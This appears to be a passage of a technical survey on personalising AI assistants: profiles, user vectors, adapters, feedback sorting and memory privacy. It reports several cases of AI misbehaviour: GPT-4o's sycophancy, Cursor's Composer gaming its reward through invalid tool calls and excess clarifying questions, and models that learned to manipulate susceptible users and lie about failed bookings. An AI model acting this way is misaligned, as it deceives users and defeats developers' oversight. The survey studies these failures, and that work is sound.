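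For Ana, good instructions would keep her code preference when she asks for a function and remove it when she asks for a tutorial. Across 13 tasks and three models, the shortened profiles beat the full ones in 33 of 39 cases and used 23% of the tokens. The average gain over all 39 cases was 3.8 points. Part of that gain came from the test's design, which merged two people's histories into one profile. With unmerged profiles, the average gains were 1.3 and 1.7 points.

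The model that wrote the profile receives no credit, and most of the information seems to be lost when the profile is written. Better selection can't restore a correction that the model left out. In an audit, only 34% of the preferences that the test questions relied on could be recovered from the full profiles, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had written without special training, and 30% could be recovered from the shortened profiles.

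### Text compared with a user vector

Ana can read a text profile and see whether the system has understood her. But a summariser trained only for its effect on another model might learn to write in a code that she can't read. To discourage this, Chen and colleagues penalise the summariser for departing from ordinary writing. In their trained summaries, 99.8% of the tokens were common English words, and they found no garbled strings. A readable summary can still be vague, and the model may not act on it as Ana would expect.

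Text is also easier to correct than a user vector. Ana could add "except in Rust" to her note, an exception that a vector often can't represent. Nam and colleagues suggested letting users edit their summaries but did not test how well the models respond to edits.

A text summary is easier to move between models than a vector, though it doesn't always remain useful. Chen and colleagues gave their ELIX summaries to eight other models without further training, and the personalised answers won 70.8% of comparisons on average, compared with 55.8% when the summaries came from an untrained summariser. On Roleplay, answers using the trained summariser's summaries won only 52.6%. Summaries are harder to transfer between subjects. AlignXplore+ summaries of people's preferences in forum discussions predicted 74.9% of their choices of news articles, but summaries based on news clicks predicted only 51.1%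 of choices in discussions, about the same as guessing.

A text record can hold conditions and reasons, but it handles quantities badly. *Bounded Personas Match Retrieval on Classification but Not Regression* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared a written profile of about 250 tokens with a search that put a few of the user's past items in the prompt. The two were about equally accurate at predicting how someone would categorise a news article, at roughly 75% and 76%. For predicting product ratings from 1 to 5, the average error was 0.455 with the profile, 0.285 with a search that supplied five past reviews, and 0.500 with no information about the user. The profile had therefore captured little about how generously each person scored, which a vector can hold in a single number.

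Chen and colleagues' results allow a direct comparison of the methods' accuracy and the compute needed to run them. All four methods in the table also trained the policy. LoRe and PAL represent each user by one learned token, a user vector in the prompt. The media reviews in the Review dataset vary in tone and length.

| Record of the user | Tokens added to each request | ELIX | Review | Roleplay |
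|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw examples of past choices | About 3,000 | 73.9% | 95.1% | 65.3% |
| Vector (LoRe) | 1 | 63.3% | 83.5% | 66.8% |
| Vector (PAL, better version) | 1 | 64.8% | 92.5% | 66.9% |
| Trained summary (POPI) | 53 to 321 | 80.1% | 95.8% | 72.4% |

The summaries were more accurate on all three datasets. However, an experimenter defined these users with written personas, which probably favours a method that writes descriptions. The PRISM follow-up doesn't settle the question, because it compared a user-vector model trained on PRISM with a written-description model that wasn't. We don't yet have a test in which real users compare a trained summary with a trained vector.

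The vector takes the least compute to run, but a text summary adds only a few hundred tokens per request, compared with thousands for raw history. The system also writes the summary once and reuses it until something changes. Text seems the better choice for a preference like Ana's, which fits in one sentence.

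## Storing a user's preferences in model weights

A written note takes little compute and Ana can read it, so a developer needs a good reason to train weights for her instead. A note may fail to override a model's default behaviour, as MemPABench showed for short answers and hidden reasoning. Some preferences are also hard to put into words. A user may feel that a draft doesn't sound like them without being able to say why, but an adapter can learn their style from their writing.

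Shen and colleagues compared trained weights with written instructions. Both systems used the same guess about what the user wanted, but one put it in the prompt as a sentence and the other used it to switch on an adapter. An AI judge preferred the adapter's answers 61.7% of the time for single requests and 55.3% for tutoring conversations. Three volunteers, who did not know which system wrote each answer, preferred the adapter's 56.3% and 56.0% of the time, respectively. Each volunteer figure comes from about 100 comparisons and could be off by nine points, so the advantage may be small. The models had only four and eight billion parameters, and larger ones may follow written instructions better.

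### One adapter per user

*Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (Tan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) gives each user a separate LoRA adapter. Its method, OPPU, first trains a model for the task on other people's data, then freezes that model and trains an adapter on one user's history. The adapter learns to predict what the user wrote or chose in the past, such as the tags she gave to films. Training the adapter requires no ratings or comparisons.

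The OPPU experiments used Llama 2 7B and the 100 most active users for each of seven tasks. The average length of a user's history ranged from 56 to 960 items across tasks. In film tagging, accuracy was 47.8% without personalisation, 58.7% with the most relevant past item in the prompt, 60.0% with an adapter and 62.6% with both. In predicting star ratings, the adapter reduced the average error from 0.22 to 0.18, while a retrieved review reduced it only to 0.21. Weights seem to capture how generously a user rates, which written profiles capture poorly.

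An adapter affects every request, so it doesn't depend on a search finding the right note. To test this, Tan and colleagues kept only the 100 past items least similar to each request. When the task was to identify which paper a researcher had cited, accuracy with retrieval fell from 65.9%, the same as the unpersonalised model, to 62.6%. The adapter's accuracy stayed at 68.3%.

This could help Ana, because her correction "just the code from now on" rarely resembles her next request. But OPPU learns from what people write, and Ana's code shows how she programs, not how she wants an assistant to answer. Her adapter would have to learn from her corrections, for example through SDPO, which Kleine Buening and colleagues used to train a separate model for each simulated user.

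*A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (2025) notes that separate adapters take a lot of computation and storage when there are many users. One of OPPU's successors, PER-PCS, reduces both by letting users share pieces of their adapters and assemble new adapters from those pieces.

### Combining a few shared adapters

If a tenth of users want code without explanation, they could all share one adapter. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, trained one adapter for each of six preferences, which formed three opposing pairs: simple or expert, concise or detailed, and friendly or unfriendly. To serve someone who wants simple, concise and friendly answers, the system averages the weights of the three matching models:

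W = w₁W₁ + w₂W₂ + w₃W₃, with w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1

Six adapters, two for each of three pairs of preferences, cover eight combinations, and 20 adapters for ten pairs would cover 1,024. Crowdworkers preferred the averaged models to a model prompted with the preferences in 62.5% of comparisons, leaving out ties. They preferred the averaged models in only 43.8% of comparisons with a single model trained on all eight combinations with the preferences in its prompt, though GPT-4 as judge slightly favoured the averaged models, at 53.0%. The main advantage of averaging is that a developer can add a preference without retraining the adapters for the others.

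Averaging can also dilute each preference. Shen and colleagues' method, Persona Learning from Feedback (PLF), combines adapters differently and trains them on comments about individual responses. For single requests, they trained four adapters, two for tone (warm and impersonal) and two for depth (concise and thorough). Training each adapter takes four steps:

1. The model, with the adapter on, answers a request. Its prompt does not mention the preference.
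2. A critic model reads the answer and a description of the preference. It writes what to change and what to keep, and decides whether the answer needs any change.
3. If the answer needs no change, a feedback gate excludes it from training.
4. Otherwise, a teacher reads the request, the description and the critic's comments, and computes its own probabilities for each token of the answer. Training moves the adapter's probabilities towards the teacher's.

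The loss is

loss = (1/N) Σᵢ gᵢ Σₜ KL( p_teacher ‖ p_adapter )

where gᵢ is 0 if the gate excludes answer i and 1 otherwise, t runs over the answer's tokens, and N is the total number of tokens. The teacher is the original model without an adapter, and its weights stay frozen, so an adapter's mistakes can't alter the teacher that corrects them. In the tutoring version, a simulated student's next message replaces the critic's comments, much as Ana's reply could.

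Overall, models trained with the gate won 60.9% of comparisons with models trained on every answer, but the gain came mainly from requests for a warm or impersonal tone. On requests only for concise answers, which are closest to Ana's preference, the gated models won 48.4%.

When a request arrives, a small classifier called a router reads the model's internal representation of it and picks at most one adapter from each pair. If it picks two, PLF adds them together and subtracts some of their opposites. For a warm and concise answer, the combined change to the weights is

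0.75 × warm − 0.25 × impersonal + 0.75 × concise − 0.25 × thorough

A simplified case shows why subtraction helps. Suppose every adapter contains the same general change c, the warm and impersonal adapters are c + d and c − d, and the concise and thorough ones are c + e and c − e. Adding the warm and concise adapters gives 2c + d + e, which doubles the general change. Averaging them gives c + d/2 + e/2, which halves both preferences. The signed combination gives c + d + e, which keeps the general change and both preferences at full strength. In a test on 100 requests, adding won 39% of comparisons with a prompted model, averaging won 50% and the signed combination won 70%. The 70% figure may be a little high, because Shen and colleagues used half of these requests to choose how strongly to apply tone in thorough answers.

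On 499 new requests, PLF won between 74% and 77% of comparisons with the original model and with each adapter used alone. It won 59.6% against adapters whose teacher had seen the preference but no comments, so the comments helped. Combining adapters worked best for warm, concise answers and gave no clear gain for impersonal, concise ones.

The router chose correctly for 426 of the 499 requests, but the researchers had rewritten every request to hint at the preference, for example by adding "Keep it friendly and short, please!" Ana's request for a date-parsing function contains no such hint. A developer could store a note such as "use the no-explanation adapter for code" that switches the adapter on. Ana could still read and delete the note, and the adapter would help the model follow her preference.

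### Generating an adapter from a profile

A hypernetwork is a network that outputs the weights of another network. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*, trained one to write adapters. Their system, Profile-to-PEFT, turns a text summary of the user and two relevant past items into an embedding. From this, the hypernetwork produces the matrices A and B for each part of the model that the adapter changes. Training minimises

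E[ loss( base model + adapter(profile of u), later data from u ) ]

averaged over many users u. The hypernetwork thus learns what kind of adapter suits what kind of profile, and can write one for a new user without any training on her data.

Across the classification tasks, Profile-to-PEFT reached 58.0% accuracy, compared with 56.8% for OPPU and 50.5% for the unpersonalised model. OPPU predicted ratings more accurately, with an average error of 0.28 compared with 0.38 for Profile-to-PEFT. The generated adapters depended heavily on the written summary. In a test on users unlike those in the training data, accuracy was 58.1% with the full profile, 56.2% with the summary alone and 53.8% with only the retrieved items. If the summary leaves out Ana's correction, the adapter probably won't reflect it.

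*LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (Augenstein, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for phones, which can run a small model but generally lack the memory to train it. The hypernetwork reads eight examples of a user's writing. The table gives results for Gemma 3 1B on ROUGE-1, a score from 0 to 100 for how many words the output shares with what the user wrote.

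| Method | Product reviews | Reddit posts | Titles of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter for everyone | 33.1 | 26.7 | 41.2 |
| Up to eight examples in the prompt | 32.6 | 23.1 | 41.0 |
| Adapter trained on the eight examples | 33.3 | 26.8 | 41.3 |
| Adapter generated from the eight examples | 34.1 | 27.7 | 41.7 |

Generated adapters scored highest, but the differences are small, and the adapters trained on eight examples received only two updates. However, the generated adapters improved the model's predictions of the user's actual text for only 40% of reviewers and 19% of Reddit users, while training on the examples improved these predictions for nearly everyone. A hypernetwork trained with a different objective improved them for at least 96% of users and still had higher ROUGE-1 scores than the other methods.

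Augenstein and colleagues warn that a hypernetwork works best for people whose preferences resemble those of its training users or fall between them. Ana's taste is common enough for a hypernetwork to learn, but the researchers expect only direct training to help much when someone's preferences are very unusual.

### What a million adapters cost

The size of a LoRA adapter is proportional to its rank. Shen and colleagues' tutoring adapters for Llama 3.1 8B have rank 32 and 83.9 million weights each, so at rank 8 they would have about 21 million. At two bytes per weight, a rank-8 adapter takes up 42 megabytes per user, or 42 terabytes for a million users. A user vector of 32 four-byte numbers takes up 128 bytes, or 128 megabytes for a million users.

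A developer can buy 42 terabytes of disk space, but fast memory is harder to provide. On a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, the 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes, leaving room for at most about 1,500 adapters. The system would have to fetch most users' adapters from slower storage when those users send a request.

Training also takes a long time. OPPU took 20.4 seconds per user in Tan and colleagues' tests, or 237 days for a million users trained one after another. Profile-to-PEFT took 0.57 seconds per user, or about a week for a million. Training the hypernetwork took seven and a half hours, so Profile-to-PEFT saves time overall only after about 1,450 users.

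Once an adapter is in place, it adds little delay. The unpersonalised model took 32 milliseconds per request, OPPU took 36 and Profile-to-PEFT took 40. Requests took 67 milliseconds with a written profile in the prompt and 462 with a full history.

### How adapters fail

When an adapter has too little data, it does no better on the user's new requests than an adapter trained on all users' data. A developer can also test adapters by swapping them between users. If the results don't get worse, the adapters hold nothing specific to each user. Augenstein and colleagues' generated adapters passed this test. With another user's examples, the score for reviews fell from 34.1 to 31.9, below the 33.1 of the adapter trained on all users' data.

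Training a model towards a preference can also damage its other abilities. Shen and colleagues tested PLF on knowledge, mathematics, conversation and following instructions. The largest drops were 1.1 and 1.5 points on following instructions, and none was statistically significant. Such tests can miss subtler changes. In the PRISM follow-up, Kirk and colleagues found that the models trained on people's choices, whether pooled or personal, scored half a point higher for sycophancy on a ten-point scale, and that participants tended to prefer more sycophantic answers.

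None of Shen and colleagues' four tests measures whether a model still refuses dangerous requests. An adapter modifies how the matrices shaped by safety training behave, so a developer should repeat the refusal tests with the adapter switched on. That is manageable for a few shared adapters, but with a million personal ones, the developer could probably test only a sample.

Stale preferences are harder to fix in weights than in text. OPPU trains on a user's whole history, though Tan and colleagues acknowledge that interests change and can conflict. If Ana starts teaching and wants explanations again, she will notice that her assistant still leaves them out, but she can't delete that preference as she could delete a line of text. The system has to train a new adapter without the old corrections, which is possible only if it kept her data. With a hypernetwork, she could edit her written profile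 and get a new adapter in under a second.

Routers can also be slow to respond when preferences change. When simulated students changed their preferred teaching style partway through a lesson, PLF's router switched at the first opportunity in 40% of lessons and never switched in 34%, though some of those lessons had only a turn or two left after the change.

Deleting Ana's data must include deleting her adapter. Tan and colleagues warn that someone might reverse-engineer a generated adapter to learn sensitive facts about the user.

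Adapters also stop working properly when the developer replaces the base model. If the new model's matrices have different sizes, the old adapter won't load. If the sizes match, it will load but may behave unpredictably, because it was trained to work with the old weights. The developer then has to retrain every personal adapter from stored data, or retrain the hypernetwork and generate all the adapters again. With PLF, only the shared adapters and the router need retraining.

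### Choosing where to keep a correction

Ana's correction should first be stored as a written note, since a single message is enough to write one. If the model keeps explaining its code despite the note, the next thing to try is a shared adapter trained to leave out explanations. A personal adapter makes sense only if she has a long history and wants something that neither a note nor a shared adapter can provide.

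| Where the correction is kept | Data needed | When it takes effect | Cost | Can Ana read it? | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | One message | Next reply | A few tokens in the prompt | Yes | Say otherwise or start a new conversation |
| Per-user memory | One message | Next request, if the system finds the note | Up to a few hundred tokens per request | Yes | Edit or delete the note |
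| User vector | About 10 to 30 comparisons | After a quick refit | 128 bytes per user, plus training the shared features | Barely | Refit without the correction |
| Per-user adapter | Dozens to hundreds of examples, or about eight with a hypernetwork | After about 20 seconds of training, or under a second with a hypernetwork | About 42 MB per user at rank 8 | No | Retrain without the correction, or edit the profile and generate a new adapter |
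| Shared weights | Thousands of comparisons from many people | After the next training run | A training run, but no storage per user | No | Train again, which affects every user |

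## Deciding what one user's feedback may change

Ana's preference for code without explanation should change only her own assistant, but some of her other corrections could help everyone. If she reports that a date-parsing function crashes on 29 February, anyone who asks for such a function would benefit from the fix. If she asks the assistant to stop refusing dangerous requests, the developer shouldn't make that change, even for her. A developer therefore has to sort corrections before storing them or training on them.

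Training methods don't make this distinction by themselves. Kleine Buening and colleagues designed SDPO to learn from bug reports, complaints about a missed format and requests for a different tone, and it applies the same kind of update to all of them. If the developer uses Ana's feedback to train the shared weights, both her bug report and her taste affect the model that everyone uses.

### Taste, errors and safety rules

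| Ana's message | Kind of correction | Her own assistant | The shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Just the code from now on." | Taste | Save the preference | No change |
| "This crashes on 29 February." | Error | Fix the answer | Candidate for training, once a test confirms the bug |
| "From now on, help me get into other people's accounts." | Request to relax a safety rule | Refuse, and save nothing | No change |

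To tell taste from error, a developer can ask whether a user with the opposite taste would object to the change. People who like explanations would object to losing them, but nobody wants a date parser that crashes. The developer can also check an error without relying on Ana's word, in this case by running the function on 29 February 2028. If she insists that 2100 will be a leap year, the check fails and the correction should be discarded, because even saving it for her alone would make her assistant give her wrong dates. But if she says that her company writes the day before the month, that is a fact about her work, and the assistant should save it for her alone.

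A private setting can't make the third request acceptable, because granting it would harm the people whose accounts Ana wants to enter. Some complaints about refusals report errors rather than ask for a rule to be relaxed. For example, Ana might complain that the assistant misread the word "kill" and refused to explain how to kill a frozen program. A reviewer should check her report, and the fix should then go to everyone.

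Some messages are harder to sort. Suppose the assistant writes Ana a login form and adds two paragraphs about how attackers exploit such forms. She replies, "Stop going on about security." If she means the paragraphs, this is a matter of taste, but if the assistant takes her to mean the protections in the code as well, it might write a form that exposes the passwords of everyone who signs up, and those people never agreed to the risk. The assistant should save a note that she doesn't want security explanations and keep writing secure code. If she later asks for something that would expose other people's data, it should give a one-line warning even if that annoys her. If she asks for an unprotected form to test on her own computer with made-up data, the assistant can write it, but it shouldn't treat that as a preference for later work.

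When the developer can't tell what kind of correction a message is, and the message poses no risk to others, storing it in Ana's own memory is safer because she can delete a mistaken note. If thousands of users separately ask for bare code, the developer may change the default, but should do so deliberately and keep explanations available to those who want them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

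OpenAI's experience with ChatGPT shows what can happen when user ratings go straight into shared training. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it agreed with or flattered users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. It also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

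OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave more detail on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The GPT‑4o update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, stored memories about users had made the sycophancy worse, but the company had no evidence that memory increased it broadly.

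According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial on its own. Several harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose, for example, that the main reward scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the difference 0.4 points towards flattery. The candid answer leads by 0.6 points after one change and by 0.2 after two, but trails by 0.2 after all three. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that writes both answers equally often, the trained policy flatters the user 0.2% of the time after one change, so testing each change separately would reveal almost no flattery. After all three changes, it flatters the user 88% of the time.

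The combined update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares the results with the old one, the people who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the evaluations required for a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user signals, and later called this the wrong decision.

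OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs ratings as one of their measures. The test relied partly on the same kind of feedback that the new reward had trained the model to seek, so it wasn't an independent check. Users' ratings are also an unreliable way to find such problems. *Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed ChatGPT users and found that they mostly gave feedback about how well the system performed, and less often about harmful, biased or misleading answers.

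OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and then spent about 24 hours restoring the previous version. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B results looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small updates. It said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, but did not promise to stop using ratings. It also planned to let users choose between several default personalities, accepting that "a single default can't capture every preference".

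### Training on live responses at Cursor

Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, trains on its users' responses far more often. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, published by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in March 2026, describes how the company updates its coding model, Composer. Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then runs a set of tests and releases the new version if it finds no significant regression. The cycle takes about five hours, so the model learns almost entirely from responses to its own recent work rather than to an older version's.

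In an A/B test, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the model responded 10.3% faster. These gains are small, but whether an edit survives is probably a better measure than a thumbs-up. A programmer can give a thumbs-up right away because an answer flatters her, but she has to keep working with any code she leaves in place.

Composer still found ways to earn reward without doing better work. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed instruction to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since the reward didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. The share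 of responses with edits fell until the team noticed and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a benchmark, so each attempt to cheat works like a bug report. But this depends on users being able to see the problem. The team found the excess of clarifying questions by monitoring how often the model edited code. The model could still be rewarded for code with a security hole that no programmer notices. Like any pooled training, this system would also lose Ana's taste, but Cursor is exploring versions for particular organisations, which would help her if her colleagues share that taste.

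### Models that learn whom to manipulate

A model trained on user approval can also learn to behave badly with only some users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and used a method that learns from single responses marked good or bad. In each round, the model talked to the users, received their ratings and trained on them. They repeated this until the ratings stopped improving.

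They built four kinds of conversation, with about 128,000 different openings in total:

- In therapy-style chats, users wanted support for harmful behaviour, such as drug use, and rewarded the model for giving it.
- In booking requests, the booking tool failed, but users could not see the error.
- In requests for advice, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and if they did, they had a good experience and tended to rate the model more highly.
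- In political conversations, users rewarded agreement.

When every simulated user could be influenced in these ways, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged drug use and agreed with extreme political views. When a booking failed, it claimed it had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

Most real people would not reward a therapist for encouraging an addiction. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users, of whom as few as 2% would reward harmful encouragement. The background text implied that these users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the susceptible users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even in versions where the text didn't describe the susceptible users as gullible.

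Ordinary checks could easily miss this. If a model misbehaves with all of the susceptible 2% and nobody else, a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing nothing wrong. In the 2% experiment, the trained model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no different from those of the original.

Williams and colleagues tried mixing ordinary safety data into the training data, up to three-quarters of the total, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. In the therapy setting, the model scored better on standard tests but still behaved harmfully, which could mislead a developer. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations with harmful responses from the training data. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from lying that bookings had succeeded, but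 the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect. Developers therefore need to sort feedback before training, but sorting alone is not enough.

We can't infer from these experiments how often real users would reward such behaviour, because the researchers chose situations in which they expected problems and used language models to play the users. But the harmful behaviour also appeared when they trained Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it is not limited to one model.

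The result matters for personalisation because a model needs some information about a user to tailor its tricks to them. A model trained on paid raters' judgements usually has no information about the rater, so it can learn only tricks that work on people in general. A per-user memory or user vector gives it much more information about the user. Williams and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with a separate adapter for each user. A developer can reduce the risk by training Ana's assistant on specific preferences, such as whether to explain code, rather than on her general approval.

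### Feedback from people who want to change the model for others

Some users may deliberately give false feedback. Even a few such users can alter a shared model, and the methods developers commonly use offer little protection. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a single dishonest rater can, in the worst case, make a shared policy almost useless to the group.

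The same work shows that if a training method gives none of its k raters any reason to lie, it may achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible average benefit, or a tenth with ten raters. The proof relies on a classic result about voting, which implies that such a method must either always follow one particular rater or always choose between the same two options, and both can turn out badly for everyone else.

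A less demanding defence estimates each rater's preferences separately and then takes the median. Suppose four raters weight explanations at 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and a fifth exaggerates and reports −20. The average is −3.16, so the shared model would stop explaining its code. The median is 1.0, which is close to what the honest raters want. Under some assumptions about the available policies and the data, a version of this method provably gives raters little reason to lie and approaches the best policy as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow.

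Another defence limits the damage from false comparisons without trying to identify them. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, remove or give less weight to the comparisons that would affect training most if someone had reversed them, which are the pairs whose two responses differ most. This makes training less accurate when all the feedback is honest, and the possible error grows with the share of comparisons removed. A pair in which only one response includes an explanation may be among the first removed, although such pairs reveal Ana's taste. The proofs cover a simplified type of policy, and the tests on other types are preliminary.

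*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists further options, including voting rules that are harder to manipulate than the Borda count, models of how raters differ, and richer feedback than a choice between two responses. A developer can also cap how much any one account contributes to shared training.

Most of these defences treat unusual feedback as suspicious, and Ana's honest feedback is unusual. In the median example, her real dislike of explanations would have no more influence than the exaggerated score. This is acceptable for the shared model if her preference can be stored elsewhere. The system can accept what she says when updating the memory it keeps for her, because a false statement about her taste would mainly affect her.

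### Who sets the limits

In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) proposed three levels of control over which preferences users may set for themselves. The law rules out some things completely, such as incitement to genocide. Within the law, each provider sets its own limits on behaviour that may harm society or that people disagree about. One provider might allow an assistant with far-left or far-right values, while another might permit only centrist ones. Users decide everything else, including style, reading level and what the assistant remembers. Ana's preference for bare code clearly belongs at this user level.

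The opposing worry, which Kirk and colleagues share, is that providers will use their position to override legitimate differences. They call earlier practice the "tyranny of the crowdworker" because it typically relied on feedback from fewer than 100 people who followed guidelines from a few developers. They mention that OpenAI's WebGPT prioritised Western and American customs when asked what a wedding looks like. *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), a longer early version of the work, counts freedom from providers' top-down constraints as a benefit of personalisation. A provider could overrule Ana on the grounds that explanations would make her a better programmer, but she can judge that better than the provider can.

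Giving users complete control is also risky, because an assistant that adapts to someone's opinions may reinforce their biases, and society may become more divided if many people use such assistants. Kirk and colleagues also caution that people may not, on reflection, endorse the preferences inferred from their behaviour. For example, someone who rewards constant agreement might not choose it if asked.

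Much of the disagreement depends on who would be harmed. Providers have a strong case for a limit when a setting could harm others, as with Ana's request for help getting into other people's accounts, but a much weaker one when a user merely has unusual tastes or opinions. Political values are difficult because one person's slanted assistant does little damage, but millions of them might do a great deal. A provider could let users choose which viewpoint an assistant argues for, but hold it to the same standard of factual accuracy for everyone. The provider should also state which limits the law requires and which it chose itself, so that users can object to the ones it chose or switch providers.

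### What users agree to when they click

According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, as of August 2026, the company may train on personal ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, and opting out covers only new conversations. A user who has opted out may not realise that if she clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. OpenAI doesn't use temporary chats to train models or create memories, and by default it doesn't train on business customers' data.

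Anthropic may use personal chats to improve its models if the user allows it, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*. It may also use conversations it has flagged for safety review. When someone rates an answer, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it. It removes the link to the user's ID before using the feedback and doesn't combine the feedback with the user's other conversations.

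Ana might click thumbs-down because she wants her own assistant to stop explaining. That click could also submit the whole conversation for shared training, including any of her employer's code she had pasted into it. Removing her ID protects her privacy but makes the rating useless for her own assistant. She may also be unable to take the feedback back, since *Constraining Participation* found that ChatGPT users couldn't change their feedback after sending it. A better interface would let her choose separately whether her assistant remembers the correction and whether it is shared for everyone's benefit.

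### Memories that nobody asked for

Automatic memory raises a similar problem of consent. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses data that 80 ChatGPT users in Europe, the United States and elsewhere obtained under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and donated. The data contained 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the users. ChatGPT had created 96% of these entries without the user explicitly asking it to remember or forget something.

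That figure may be somewhat too high, because the researchers identified requests by searching for expressions such as "remember", "note that" and "save". Ana's "Just the code from now on" contains none of these, so their method would probably count the resulting note as unrequested, although she clearly meant the assistant to keep it.

The contents of the memories are more worrying. Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to label them and found that 28% included personal data as the GDPR defines it, such as names or details of someone's economic or social position. They also found that 7% included data in the law's specially protected categories, most often about health. Yet OpenAI's guidance was that ChatGPT should not save sensitive information unless the user asked. These percentages are approximate, since GPT-4o's labels matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time on average.

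Fifty-two percent of the entries described the user's state of mind, including wishes, plans, beliefs and emotions. One recorded that a user relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because they had limited access to doctors. Such a note could help an assistant take more care, but it is also the kind of clue that models learned to exploit in Williams and colleagues' experiments.

Most memories were faithful to what people had written. On average, 84% of the words in an entry also appeared in the user's messages or earlier memories. GPT-4o rated 77% of the entries as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences, and 9% as having weak support or none. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana."

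A larger study, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026), found much the same pattern in 7,051 memory entries from 766 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A similar keyword test found no explicit request behind more than 95% of the entries. An AI classifier found health-related information in 41%, but most of these health-related entries contained background details such as age or occupation. The classifier rated only 3.6% of all entries as a high or extreme privacy risk. Some entries described a passing symptom as a lasting trait of the person. The data predates ChatGPT's newer memory system, which OpenAI calls "dreaming". That system combines information from many conversations in the background.

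One way to protect users is to change their messages before the system can extract a memory. Dash and colleagues trained models to rewrite requests so that they revealed less about the user. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" became "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" More than 94% of the rewritten requests avoided linking the user to sensitive information. This would suit a question about health, but it would be a mistake to rewrite "I want only the code", because the assistant needs to know that preference.

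Users can delete a memory only if they know about it. In Zaman and Hoque's trials, ChatGPT's "memory updated" notice didn't always appear. They call the controls coarse because users had to either search through a settings menu for individual memories or turn the feature off completely. An assistant could show Ana each new note when it saves it, and ask before saving anything about her health or beliefs.

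Deleting the note is also not enough if the system has copied its contents elsewhere. The developer should keep a record of every summary, user vector and adapter that used each note, so that the system can rebuild them when Ana deletes that note. The system can't do the same for shared weights that have already learned from her conversation, so the developer should ask for her consent before that training begins.

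## Testing whether personalisation helps the user

An assistant may store Ana's correction, follow it and keep it private, but she may still like its answers less than before. To find out whether personalisation helps, a developer has to ask users themselves to compare answers written for them with and without it.

### What to compare

A developer should test the personalised assistant against three alternatives. The first is the best unpersonalised model available, since better general training explains much of the gain in several studies. The second is the same model with the user's history pasted into its prompt, which takes very little work to build. The third is the personalised assistant using another user's data, as in the swap test for adapters.

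Answer length can distort these comparisons. In the PRISM follow-up by Kirk and colleagues, models prompted with a written description of the user gave first responses averaging 262 characters, compared with 355 for the models trained on people's choices. After the researchers adjusted for length, the prompted models no longer did significantly worse than the generic model in people's choices and rankings, and the user-vector model kept part of its lead.

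The test should include new prompts from people whose data the developer used in training and from people who are new to the system. PLUS, the method that trains a summariser, did better than a pooled reward model for known PRISM participants but worse for new ones.

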